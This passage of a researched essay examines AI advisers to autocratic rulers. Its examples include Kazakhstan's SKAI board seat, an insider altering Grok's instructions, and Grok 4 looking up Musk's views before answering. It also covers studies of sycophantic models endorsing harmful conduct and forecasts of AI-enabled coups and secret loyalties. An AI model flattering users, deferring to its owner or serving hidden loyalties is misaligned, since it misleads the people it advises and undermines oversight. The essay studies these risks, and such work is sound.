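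Several state bodies are involved in SKAI's settings. The underlying language model, Alem LLM, belongs to the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына* (2026). The computer belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. The fund uploaded its board documents going back to 2008, and it is also developing the wider SKAI system, according to *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, from the prime minister's office. The fund's management is therefore developing a member of the board that is supposed to oversee it. When the fund presented SKAI, the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would write its prompts and that the public would never learn how.

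SKAI keeps its seat only as long as the government wants it to. On March 25, 2026, the president dismissed Yerbolat Dossayev, a former finance minister and central bank governor, from his post in the presidential administration. The same day, the government removed him from the fund's board. The stock exchange, KASE, then announced in *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2026) that the board consisted of "seven people", although one of the seven was SKAI.

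The board has published no dissent by SKAI. In January 2026 Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalization, said that SKAI gives a conclusion on each item and votes accordingly, and that it had voted "for" on practically all items, like the other members. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, from the annual report, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election, but it doesn't list individual votes. Human directors of state companies also vote yes most of the time, so SKAI's record is weak evidence that it is captured and no evidence that it is independent.

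SKAI's first known contribution pleased the chairman, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov. He had just reminded the board how important it was to buy from domestic producers when SKAI supplied figures showing that such purchases had risen 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's office, 2025, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*). The same figures show that the number of producers with contracts had fallen from 516 to 497, but the official account does not comment on the drop.

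A year later, in early November 2026, the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, reported to the board that revenue was up 13% and net profit 19%, while Bektenov criticized missed deadlines, according to *Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (Kazpravda.kz, 2026). Kazpravda.kz also reported that the security service detained Zhakupov on November 11 on suspicion of corruption. On December 1 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained of ineffective boards. He noted that 57% of the fund's non-competitive purchases were deals between its own companies, and that the fund wrote the procurement rules, made the purchases and checked its own compliance.

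No court has yet ruled on Zhakupov's case. The board does not publish SKAI's conclusions, so they may have included warnings that the public cannot see. If they did not, the reason could be capture, poor data or a weak model. Either way, the arrangement was bad because the board relied for honest analysis on a system that Zhakupov's own organization developed and supplied with documents.

No reliable report describes an AI system advising China's Politburo or its Standing Committee, though this proves little because the party keeps so much secret. The known cases are at much lower levels of government. Early in 2025 many local governments installed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Shenzhen's Futian district presented "AI employees" that helped draft and check documents. The Politburo held a study session on AI that April, but a professor gave the lecture. If the leaders do use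 an AI adviser, it need not be as heavily censored as the systems available to ordinary citizens, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require adherence to "core socialist values", cover only services offered to the public.

### How the settings shape the answers

The best public evidence of what settings can do comes from Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's pay, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject on which Musk had often posted. The next day, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's standing instructions to make it give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop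 employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor the answers around the clock.

One person had changed the answers a very large audience received, despite a rule requiring others to approve the change. Users noticed within hours because the answers were absurd. They might have taken far longer to notice an instruction that slanted Grok's answers only when somebody asked about South Africa.

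In July 2025 Grok deferred to Musk without any instruction to do so. xAI had just released Grok 4, which showed users a summary of its reasoning. Some saw that it looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own on contested subjects. Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduced this by asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". Willison read the model's standing instructions and found no order to consult Musk.

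xAI gave its explanation on July 15. When a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. It also knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction that the answers should come from the model's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

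This resembles the experiment in *Loyalty Capture*, where AI models favored a supervisor after learning only whom they reported to. An AI adviser that can search an autocracy's official press would find the leader's opinion on almost everything. A leader may therefore get a loyal adviser without ordering anyone to make it loyal. This is a guess based on one chatbot's behavior, and a careful operator could prevent that behavior, as xAI tried to do.

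The Grok episodes came to light because many people used the system and could see some of its reasoning. A council's adviser would have perhaps a dozen users. SKAI, for example, runs in a closed system for a handful of directors.

### Flattery without an order

Many AI models flatter their users even when nobody has tampered with the settings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published by Myra Cheng and colleagues in *Science* in March 2026, compared the answers of 11 leading models with human answers to the same requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster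 in 51% of cases. When users described harmful or illegal conduct, the models endorsed it in 47% of cases.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. Some participants read answers to an imagined dispute, while others discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. A single exchange with a flattering AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also preferred the flattering AI and trusted it more.

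This preference for flattery would matter if a ruling council chose between two AI advisers by trying both for a month. The council might pick the flatterer in good faith, without the leader having to rig the choice. However, Cheng and colleagues studied personal quarrels, in which often no fact could prove the user wrong. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, useful information outweighed the flattery. A leader who asks an AI whether he was right to dismiss a general is in much the same position as Cheng's participants, but one who asks about next year's harvest is probably better off, provided nobody has falsified the data.

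### Measuring the tilt

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI adviser that has better information than its user about a fact on which his best choice depends. Its objective includes both accuracy and the user's welfare as he perceives it, so it tilts its advice towards what he would like to believe.

A user who understands the tilt can subtract its predictable part. He still learns less than he would from an honest adviser, because the AI's answers also depend less on the facts. A user who underestimates the tilt mistakes it for information, so his wishes distort his beliefs. Well-informed users get better advice than ignorant ones. But if users come to understand the AI's motives better, its answers may get worse even as users interpret them more accurately.

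In the model, the tilt matters least when a user's preferences and prior beliefs point the same way, and most when they diverge. This suggests that a leader who wants to attack and already expects to win loses relatively little to flattery. A leader who wants to attack but suspects he would lose is in more danger, and he is also the one honest advice might have stopped.

Egorov and Sonin also show how to measure the AI's responsiveness to the facts when nobody can change or check the facts themselves. The tester varies the user's stated preferences and stated beliefs independently of each other and compares the answers. A simplified formula, which is not theirs, shows why this can work. Suppose the AI's answer is

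answer = *r* × *F* + (1 − *r*) × *B* + *k* × *W*

where *F* is the AI's own estimate, *B* is what the user says he believes and *W* is what he says he wants (1 for success, 0 if he is indifferent). The number *r* measures how far the answer follows the facts, and *k* measures the flattery.

Suppose the AI itself gives an offensive a 30% chance of success, with *r* at 0.5 and *k* at 10 percentage points. A minister who wants the offensive and says its chances are 60% gets the answer 55%. If he asks again and says 40%, he gets 45%. His stated belief fell by 20 points and the answer fell by 10, so *r* must be one half. If he goes back to 60% but claims to be indifferent, he also gets 45%, so *k* is 10. Subtracting 10 points for flattery and 30 for his own stated belief from the original 55 leaves 15, and dividing that by one half gives 30%, the AI's real estimate. This works only because the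 weights on the facts and on the user's belief are assumed to add up to one. Real answers also vary between attempts, so he would have to ask many times.

A council could use the same idea, although this is an inference from the model and no ruling body is known to have tried it. The members could agree on one question to ask the system, assign each member a belief and a wish to claim, and read the answers aloud at the next meeting. They would have to mix the beliefs and wishes on purpose. If everyone who claimed to want the offensive also claimed to expect success, nobody could tell whether the beliefs or the wishes had caused any difference in the answers. The members should also swap accounts, in case the system treats the leader's differently.

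Comparing answers cannot expose a bias that shifts everyone's answers equally. Suppose an operator adds an instruction that raises every forecast by 20 points. The minister in the example would then get 75%, 65% and 65%. He would still find that *r* is one half and *k* is 10, and he would conclude that the AI's real estimate is 70%. False data would mislead him in the same way. To catch this, the members would need a record of past forecasts to compare with what happened, or a copy of the settings from before the change. They would also have to trust one another enough to run the test, since a leader may treat ministers who secretly test his adviser as conspirators.

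### Who may change the settings

Allies could try to control the adviser's settings beforehand instead of testing it afterward. The table compares four rules for a nine-member council that includes the leader.

| Rule for changing the settings | Who can corrupt the adviser | Who can block a repair | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | The leader | The leader | Perhaps only the operator |
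| Majority | Any five members | Any five members | The outvoted members |
| Unanimity | All nine together | Any one member | Every member |
| A separate copy for each member | Each member, but only his own copy; whoever supplies the shared model or data, all nine | Each member, but only for his own copy | Members who compare answers |

All four rules work only if nobody can get around them. xAI had a rule too, and one person evaded it. If an engineer can edit the instructions directly, a council's vote on them means little. The members could configure the machine to reject any settings without the required number of digital signatures, one for each approval. They would then need somebody they all trusted to check the machine.

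Under the first rule, the leader can order a change that no ally sees. He can also repair the adviser quickly, as xAI did in July. This is the simplest rule to run, and allies who don't think about the settings will probably end up with it.

The choice between a majority and unanimity is harder, as a simple model of a king's council shows. A king has been persecuting a religious minority, and only a unanimous vote of his nine councillors can end the persecution. Each councillor has an 80% chance of wanting to end it, regardless of what the others want. All nine agree only 13% of the time (0.8^9), so the persecution will probably continue even though most councillors probably oppose it. If a majority were enough, it would end 98% of the time.

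Unanimity would have worked much better before the persecution began. Suppose each councillor had a 30% chance of supporting the persecution then. A majority would have approved it about one time in ten, and all nine about twice in 100,000. A unanimity rule therefore protects whatever is already in place, good or bad. If an AI adviser starts out honest, unanimity makes it very hard to corrupt by a vote. If someone has already corrupted it, a single ally who benefits can block the repair.

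The council could avoid this by keeping a copy of the last settings that all nine members approved and letting any member have the system restored to that copy. A new version would still need all nine votes, so any member could block a useful update, for instance because the newer model was better at finding theft in his ministry. The arrangement also doesn't help if the original settings were slanted, and whoever wrote them has a strong reason to demand unanimity afterward.

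The comparison between an adviser and a persecuted minority has limits. Councillors can see the victims of a king's persecution, but a slightly softened forecast has no visible victim, so a council may never vote on repairing the adviser because nobody knows it needs repair. However, an AI's former settings are easy to restore if someone has kept them, while a council cannot easily undo killings or exile.

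The councillors in the model also decide independently, while real allies often do not, as the near-unanimous vote to abolish China's presidential term limit suggests. If every member votes as the leader wishes, the leader decides alone under every voting rule in the table. The model also assumes that the king obeys the vote. In Myerson's court he has to, because his captains can refuse to fight for him, but a councillor whose only power is a signature key cannot force him to.

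Giving each member his own copy of the adviser avoids the voting problem. An ally can't slant what the others hear, and no one can stop a member from keeping his own copy honest. The leader and his favorite investigator would find it harder to ruin selected ministers with partial findings, since the accused could put the same questions to their own copies. Separate copies help much less against allies who have agreed to spare one another, because those allies would not ask about each other.

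Private copies may also divide the members. In Egorov and Sonin's model, users who mistake flattery for information become polarized. A defense minister and a finance minister who each had a flattering adviser could grow more certain of opposite views of the same war, and each would have grounds to dismiss the other's printout. A leader who fears that the members might combine against him may therefore object less to nine private copies than to one report that they all hear together.

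The copies would also share the same model, hardware and data. If Samruk-Kazyna gave each director a personal SKAI, every copy would still depend on a ministry's language model, a computer run by one of the fund's companies and documents the fund had uploaded.

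## Whether AI leaves the inner circle any power to enforce

However a council arranges the signatures and copies, its members can enforce the arrangement only while the leader needs them. He needs them partly for their competence, since nobody can run every ministry alone, and partly because police officers and soldiers obey them. An AI adviser could reduce the first need, and automated policing and soldiering could reduce the second.

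### Why weak rulers hire mediocre ministers

Many autocrats did without competent ministers long before AI, and some did so deliberately. Egorov and Sonin explained why in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), a model named after the chief ministers of Muslim courts. The danger in it comes from plotters outside the court who want the vizier's help. Events happen in this order:

1. The ruler picks a vizier from candidates who differ in competence.
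2. A plotter appears, who may or may not be strong enough to win, and offers the vizier a reward for betraying the ruler.
3. The vizier forms an opinion of the plotter's strength. The more competent he is, the more often he is right.
4. He stays loyal or joins the plot.
5. If the plot succeeds, the plotter rewards him. If it fails, the ruler punishes him.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why competence is dangerous. Suppose the ruler always survives if his vizier stays loyal. For the vizier, loyalty is worth 1, joining a successful plot is worth 2, and joining a failed one is worth −2. If he thinks the plot has a probability *x* of success, he expects 4*x* − 2 from joining, so he joins only if *x* is above 75%.

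If 30% of plotters are strong, a vizier who judges them correctly 70% of the time always stays loyal, because only half the plotters he thinks are strong really are. He mistakes weak plotters for strong ones as often as he recognizes strong ones. A vizier who judges correctly 95% of the time is right about 89% of the plotters he thinks are strong, so he joins them, and 28.5% of all plots overthrow the ruler. The table shows how good a judge the ruler can employ without risking betrayal.

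| Share of plotters who are strong | Most accurate vizier who always stays loyal |
|---|---|
| 10% | Right 96% of the time |
| 30% | Right 87.5% of the time |
| 50% | Right 75% of the time |

Egorov and Sonin's main result is that weak and vulnerable rulers sacrifice competence and hire loyal mediocrities. Incentives solve the problem only partly, because an adviser is rewarded only if the ruler keeps his word and punished only if the ruler survives. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called their theory a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts.

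The vizier in this model never wants the throne for himself, but Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes unfinished work with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which he does. In that model, a ruler first decides whether to have a right-hand man. An incompetent ruler may do without one, as Idi Amin did in Uganda, because he would have to share too much to prevent a coup. Most rulers choose someone of middling ability, such as Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov. Only a very capable ruler can keep a very capable deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü in Turkey. Rulers are also more likely to govern alone when power is very lucrative, since a deputy then has more to gain from seizing it.

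In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression reduces the threat to a leader but gives him more to lose, so he puts even more weight on loyalty when choosing subordinates. Those subordinates are less competent, which contributes to worse decisions.

### Competence without ambition

An AI adviser could free a ruler from this trade-off. It has no post to protect, and a plotter cannot win it over by offering it a province. A ruler with strong enemies could keep a vizier who is right 70% of the time and get analysis from a system that is right 95% of the time. A ruler like Amin could have a capable assistant without sharing any of the proceeds of office. This is an inference, since none of these models includes AI, and it assumes that nobody but the ruler controls the system's settings.

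Ministers who lose their value as experts also lose some bargaining power. If the finance minister is the only person who understands the budget, the leader has reason to hesitate before dismissing him. Once an AI system can explain the budget, the leader can replace the minister with someone chosen only for obedience.

Under the same models, the leader has a reason to keep the AI to himself. In the example above, the mediocre vizier is safe for the leader to employ because he cannot tell strong plotters from weak ones. If he can ask a system that is right 95% of the time, he becomes as dangerous as the competent vizier. Even without asking about plots, he could learn much of what he needs from honest reports on army morale and the state's finances. A leader might accept an honest AI adviser but refuse to let his council read its findings, which would leave the AI without defenders.

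### How many allies a leader still needs

Boix and Svolik's formula gives a rough idea of how much a loyal automated force could change. With the earlier values, a leader needs 0.6 of all power to set up his coalition and 0.5 to survive in an ordinary year. If he controls 0.40 himself, he can survive the desertion of half his allies. If automation raises his own share to 0.48, he can survive the desertion of five-sixths of them:

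(0.6 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.48) = 0.1 / 0.12 = 5/6

From 0.50 upwards, as before, no rebellion by his allies can succeed.

The leader also recruits fewer allies as his share of power rises. The next table adds a crisis that the leader needs 0.55 of all power to survive, and it assumes that each ally brings 0.02.

| Leader's own share | Allies he recruits | Allies who must rebel in an ordinary year | Allies who must rebel in a crisis |
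|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.44 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.48 | 6 | All 6 | 3 |
| 0.52 | 4 | Even 4 are too few | 3 |
| 0.56 | 2 | Even 2 are too few | Even 2 are too few |

The number of rebels needed stays the same, but the number of allies who could join them shrinks. At 0.40, six of ten allies could bring the leader down even if the other four stayed out of it, but at 0.48 a single loyal ally is enough to save him.

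A leader with a 0.52 share of power is safe in an ordinary year, but in a crisis three of his four allies could remove him. As the allies' power shrinks, honest reports become more valuable to them because they have to recognize the rare moment when they could still act. The leader also has more reason to hide that moment from them.

The table assumes that automation adds to the leader's share, but that depends on who commands the machines. If the defense minister controls the drones and patrol robots, his power grows and the leader is in more danger. A leader who understands this will insist on holding the command codes himself, much as many African leaders have kept the defense ministry for themselves. Commanders could keep the independence that Chile's navy and air force had under Pinochet if each service controlled its own automated forces, but not if the president's orders took priority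 on every machine.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed forecast of such forces in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They start from the same premise as power-sharing theory, that even dictators depend on other people. Sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence, because a leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to him alone. They expect military competition to push governments to automate, and a head of state to use his position as commander-in-chief to demand that the systems obey him. After a coup, its leader could replace even his closest allies.

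An autocrat might not need to automate his whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Such small forces succeed when the rest of the army stays out of the fight. A few loyal automated units might therefore protect him, but a handful of human guards could still overthrow him. Boix and Svolik's shares of power do not capture this, because ten soldiers inside the palace may matter more than a division in the provinces.

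In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower version that requires no coup. They argue that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and is limited by their ability to refuse particular orders and their ability to overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. AI could weaken both limits, and surveillance could also let the state stop protests before they grow. Properly controlled AI systems appeal to such governments because they "do not form independent power bases".

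Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. Both need their citizens' taxes less, so they have less reason to listen to their citizens. If AI revenue went straight to the leader's office, it might weaken ruling councils too. This is an inference from Boix and Svolik's results on export concentration.

Both works are forecasts. Davidson and colleagues state that all their risk factors require AI "much more advanced" than the systems of April 2025. An army of loyal machines would also require governments to deploy such AI in important institutions. Davidson and colleagues described existing military AI as built only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping its use legal. Kulveit and colleagues argue from concepts and historical analogies. AI has improved considerably since both works appeared, but that does not mean a government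 has put loyal machines in its presidential guard.

### The people who run the machines

A leader who replaces his generals with machines still needs people to run the data centers, update the models and buy the chips. Some of them could shut down or redirect his automated police force, a more credible threat than many ministers can make now. They might therefore join the inner circle. In Meng's terms, they would have access to the state, because they could use its systems to build their own power.

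The political scientist José Kaire is less hopeful that they would restrain the leader. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), he argues that new sources of wealth let autocrats bring in new allies and weaken established elites. He notes that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology in China, and that the state has promoted AI firms in line with Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If these firms produce an elite whose success depends on Xi, that elite could become an alternative base of support for him. Kaire says it is not yet clear how far this goes.

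The engineers' power depends largely on how easily the leader can replace them. He has to bargain with them if only a few can keep the system running, but not if thousands can or if AI systems do the maintenance. Engineers also lack the meetings, ranks and common interests that help a politburo or an officer corps act together, so even those he can't easily replace might be powerless individually.

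An autocrat cannot easily arrest foreign suppliers, and a government that depends on imported chips or a foreign company's model has to consider what the supplier might refuse to sell. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) proposes spreading data centers and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democracies to prevent an extreme concentration of power. This could limit some autocrats, but chips already delivered keep working for years. Suppliers are also more likely to act over a massacre than over a falsified forecast.

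### Harari's warning to autocrats

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that autocrats themselves have reason to fear AI. He says the usual danger to an autocrat comes from his subordinates, who may overthrow him or turn him into a puppet, and that AI systems are now becoming subordinates too. Svolik's count of how dictators lose office supports his claim about the usual danger.

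Harari's historical example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of the information that reached him. His modern example is an imaginary dictator whose security algorithm wakes him at night to report that the defense minister is about to kill him, and asks for permission to strike first. If the dictator believes the algorithm, he destroys a powerful ally because of a report he cannot check. If he ignores a true report, he dies. Harari concludes that an AI system could gain power over a dictatorship more easily than over a democracy, because it would have to manipulate only one person.

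This could be a reason for a leader to keep several strong allies and let them question the AI's findings. A council that hears the case against the defense minister may notice that the evidence is weak. But a leader who fears the minister more than the AI will strike first. The story also assumes that the system has aims of its own or that somebody has given it some. The second requires much less from the technology, because an operator who can edit the reports is in roughly the position of Sejanus. Davidson and colleagues go further and worry about AI with "secret loyalties", which would appear to serve the state while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. They judged in 2025 that inserting such a loyalty undetected into a prominent system would be very difficult, but expected advances in AI to make it easier.

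An autocrat worried about hidden loyalties in his AI systems would need trusted inspectors to examine them. He would then face the vizier's problem again, because an inspector skilled enough to find a hidden loyalty could also hide one.

### Systems that refuse orders

AI developers might design their systems to refuse to help with coups. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against such help, both in the documents that specify a model's behavior and in government contracts. A security system that refused to arrest a politburo without legal grounds would keep some of the discretion that human soldiers have.

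They also explain why such rules are hard to write. The law, a commander's orders and ordinary morality can conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is. The system may lack the context to judge, or its operators may give it false information. A leader could have his own powerful AI adviser search for arguments that would persuade the military systems to obey. Governments may also hesitate to let weapons make such judgments.

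An AI that refuses only unlawful orders offers even less protection in an autocracy, because the leader often controls the law. China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit through the proper procedure, so such a system would have had no grounds to refuse to help. Dismissing a chief economist is usually legal too. A developer could instead train its model to refuse to falsify findings, whatever the law says, which would do more to keep an AI adviser honest. But a government that has its own copy of a model can retrain it or switch to another. Davidson and colleagues wrote their recommendations for democracies, where legislatures and courts could insist on them.

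### A better adviser with weaker defenders

A leader can adopt AI for advice without using it for force. The AI seats in the Emirates and Kazakhstan involve only advice. An adviser's independence is in danger when a regime uses AI for both, because the allies who might defend the adviser lose power while AI improves the regime's analysis.

Whether the leadership ends up better informed depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a human adviser notices six in ten failing policies and strong allies get 70% of his findings to the whole council. The council then hears of 42% of the failures. If an AI adviser notices nine in ten but its allies can get only 40% of its findings through, the council hears of 36%. With these invented numbers, the AI adviser does better only if at least 47% of its findings get through.

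Researchers could look for the two effects separately. If AI improves advice but nobody protects it, forecasts on harmless subjects such as rainfall should become more accurate, while forecasts that could embarrass the leader should improve less or get worse. Outsiders could check some forecasts against trading partners' records or satellite images. But they would need to see the forecasts, and a regime that hides the embarrassing ones would look more accurate than it is.

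Other useful evidence of the allies' power would include who holds the command codes for automated units, whether a leader dismisses ministers more often after acquiring such units, and whether ruling bodies keep meeting and sometimes refuse him. Comparing regimes that adopt automated forces with those that don't would be misleading by itself, since leaders who already dominate their allies may find it easiest to adopt them. The most informative cases would be leaders who still faced strong allies when they bought the systems. If, several years later, those allies could still block an appointment or save an outspoken adviser, the effect on their power would be smaller than Davidson and Kulveit expect.
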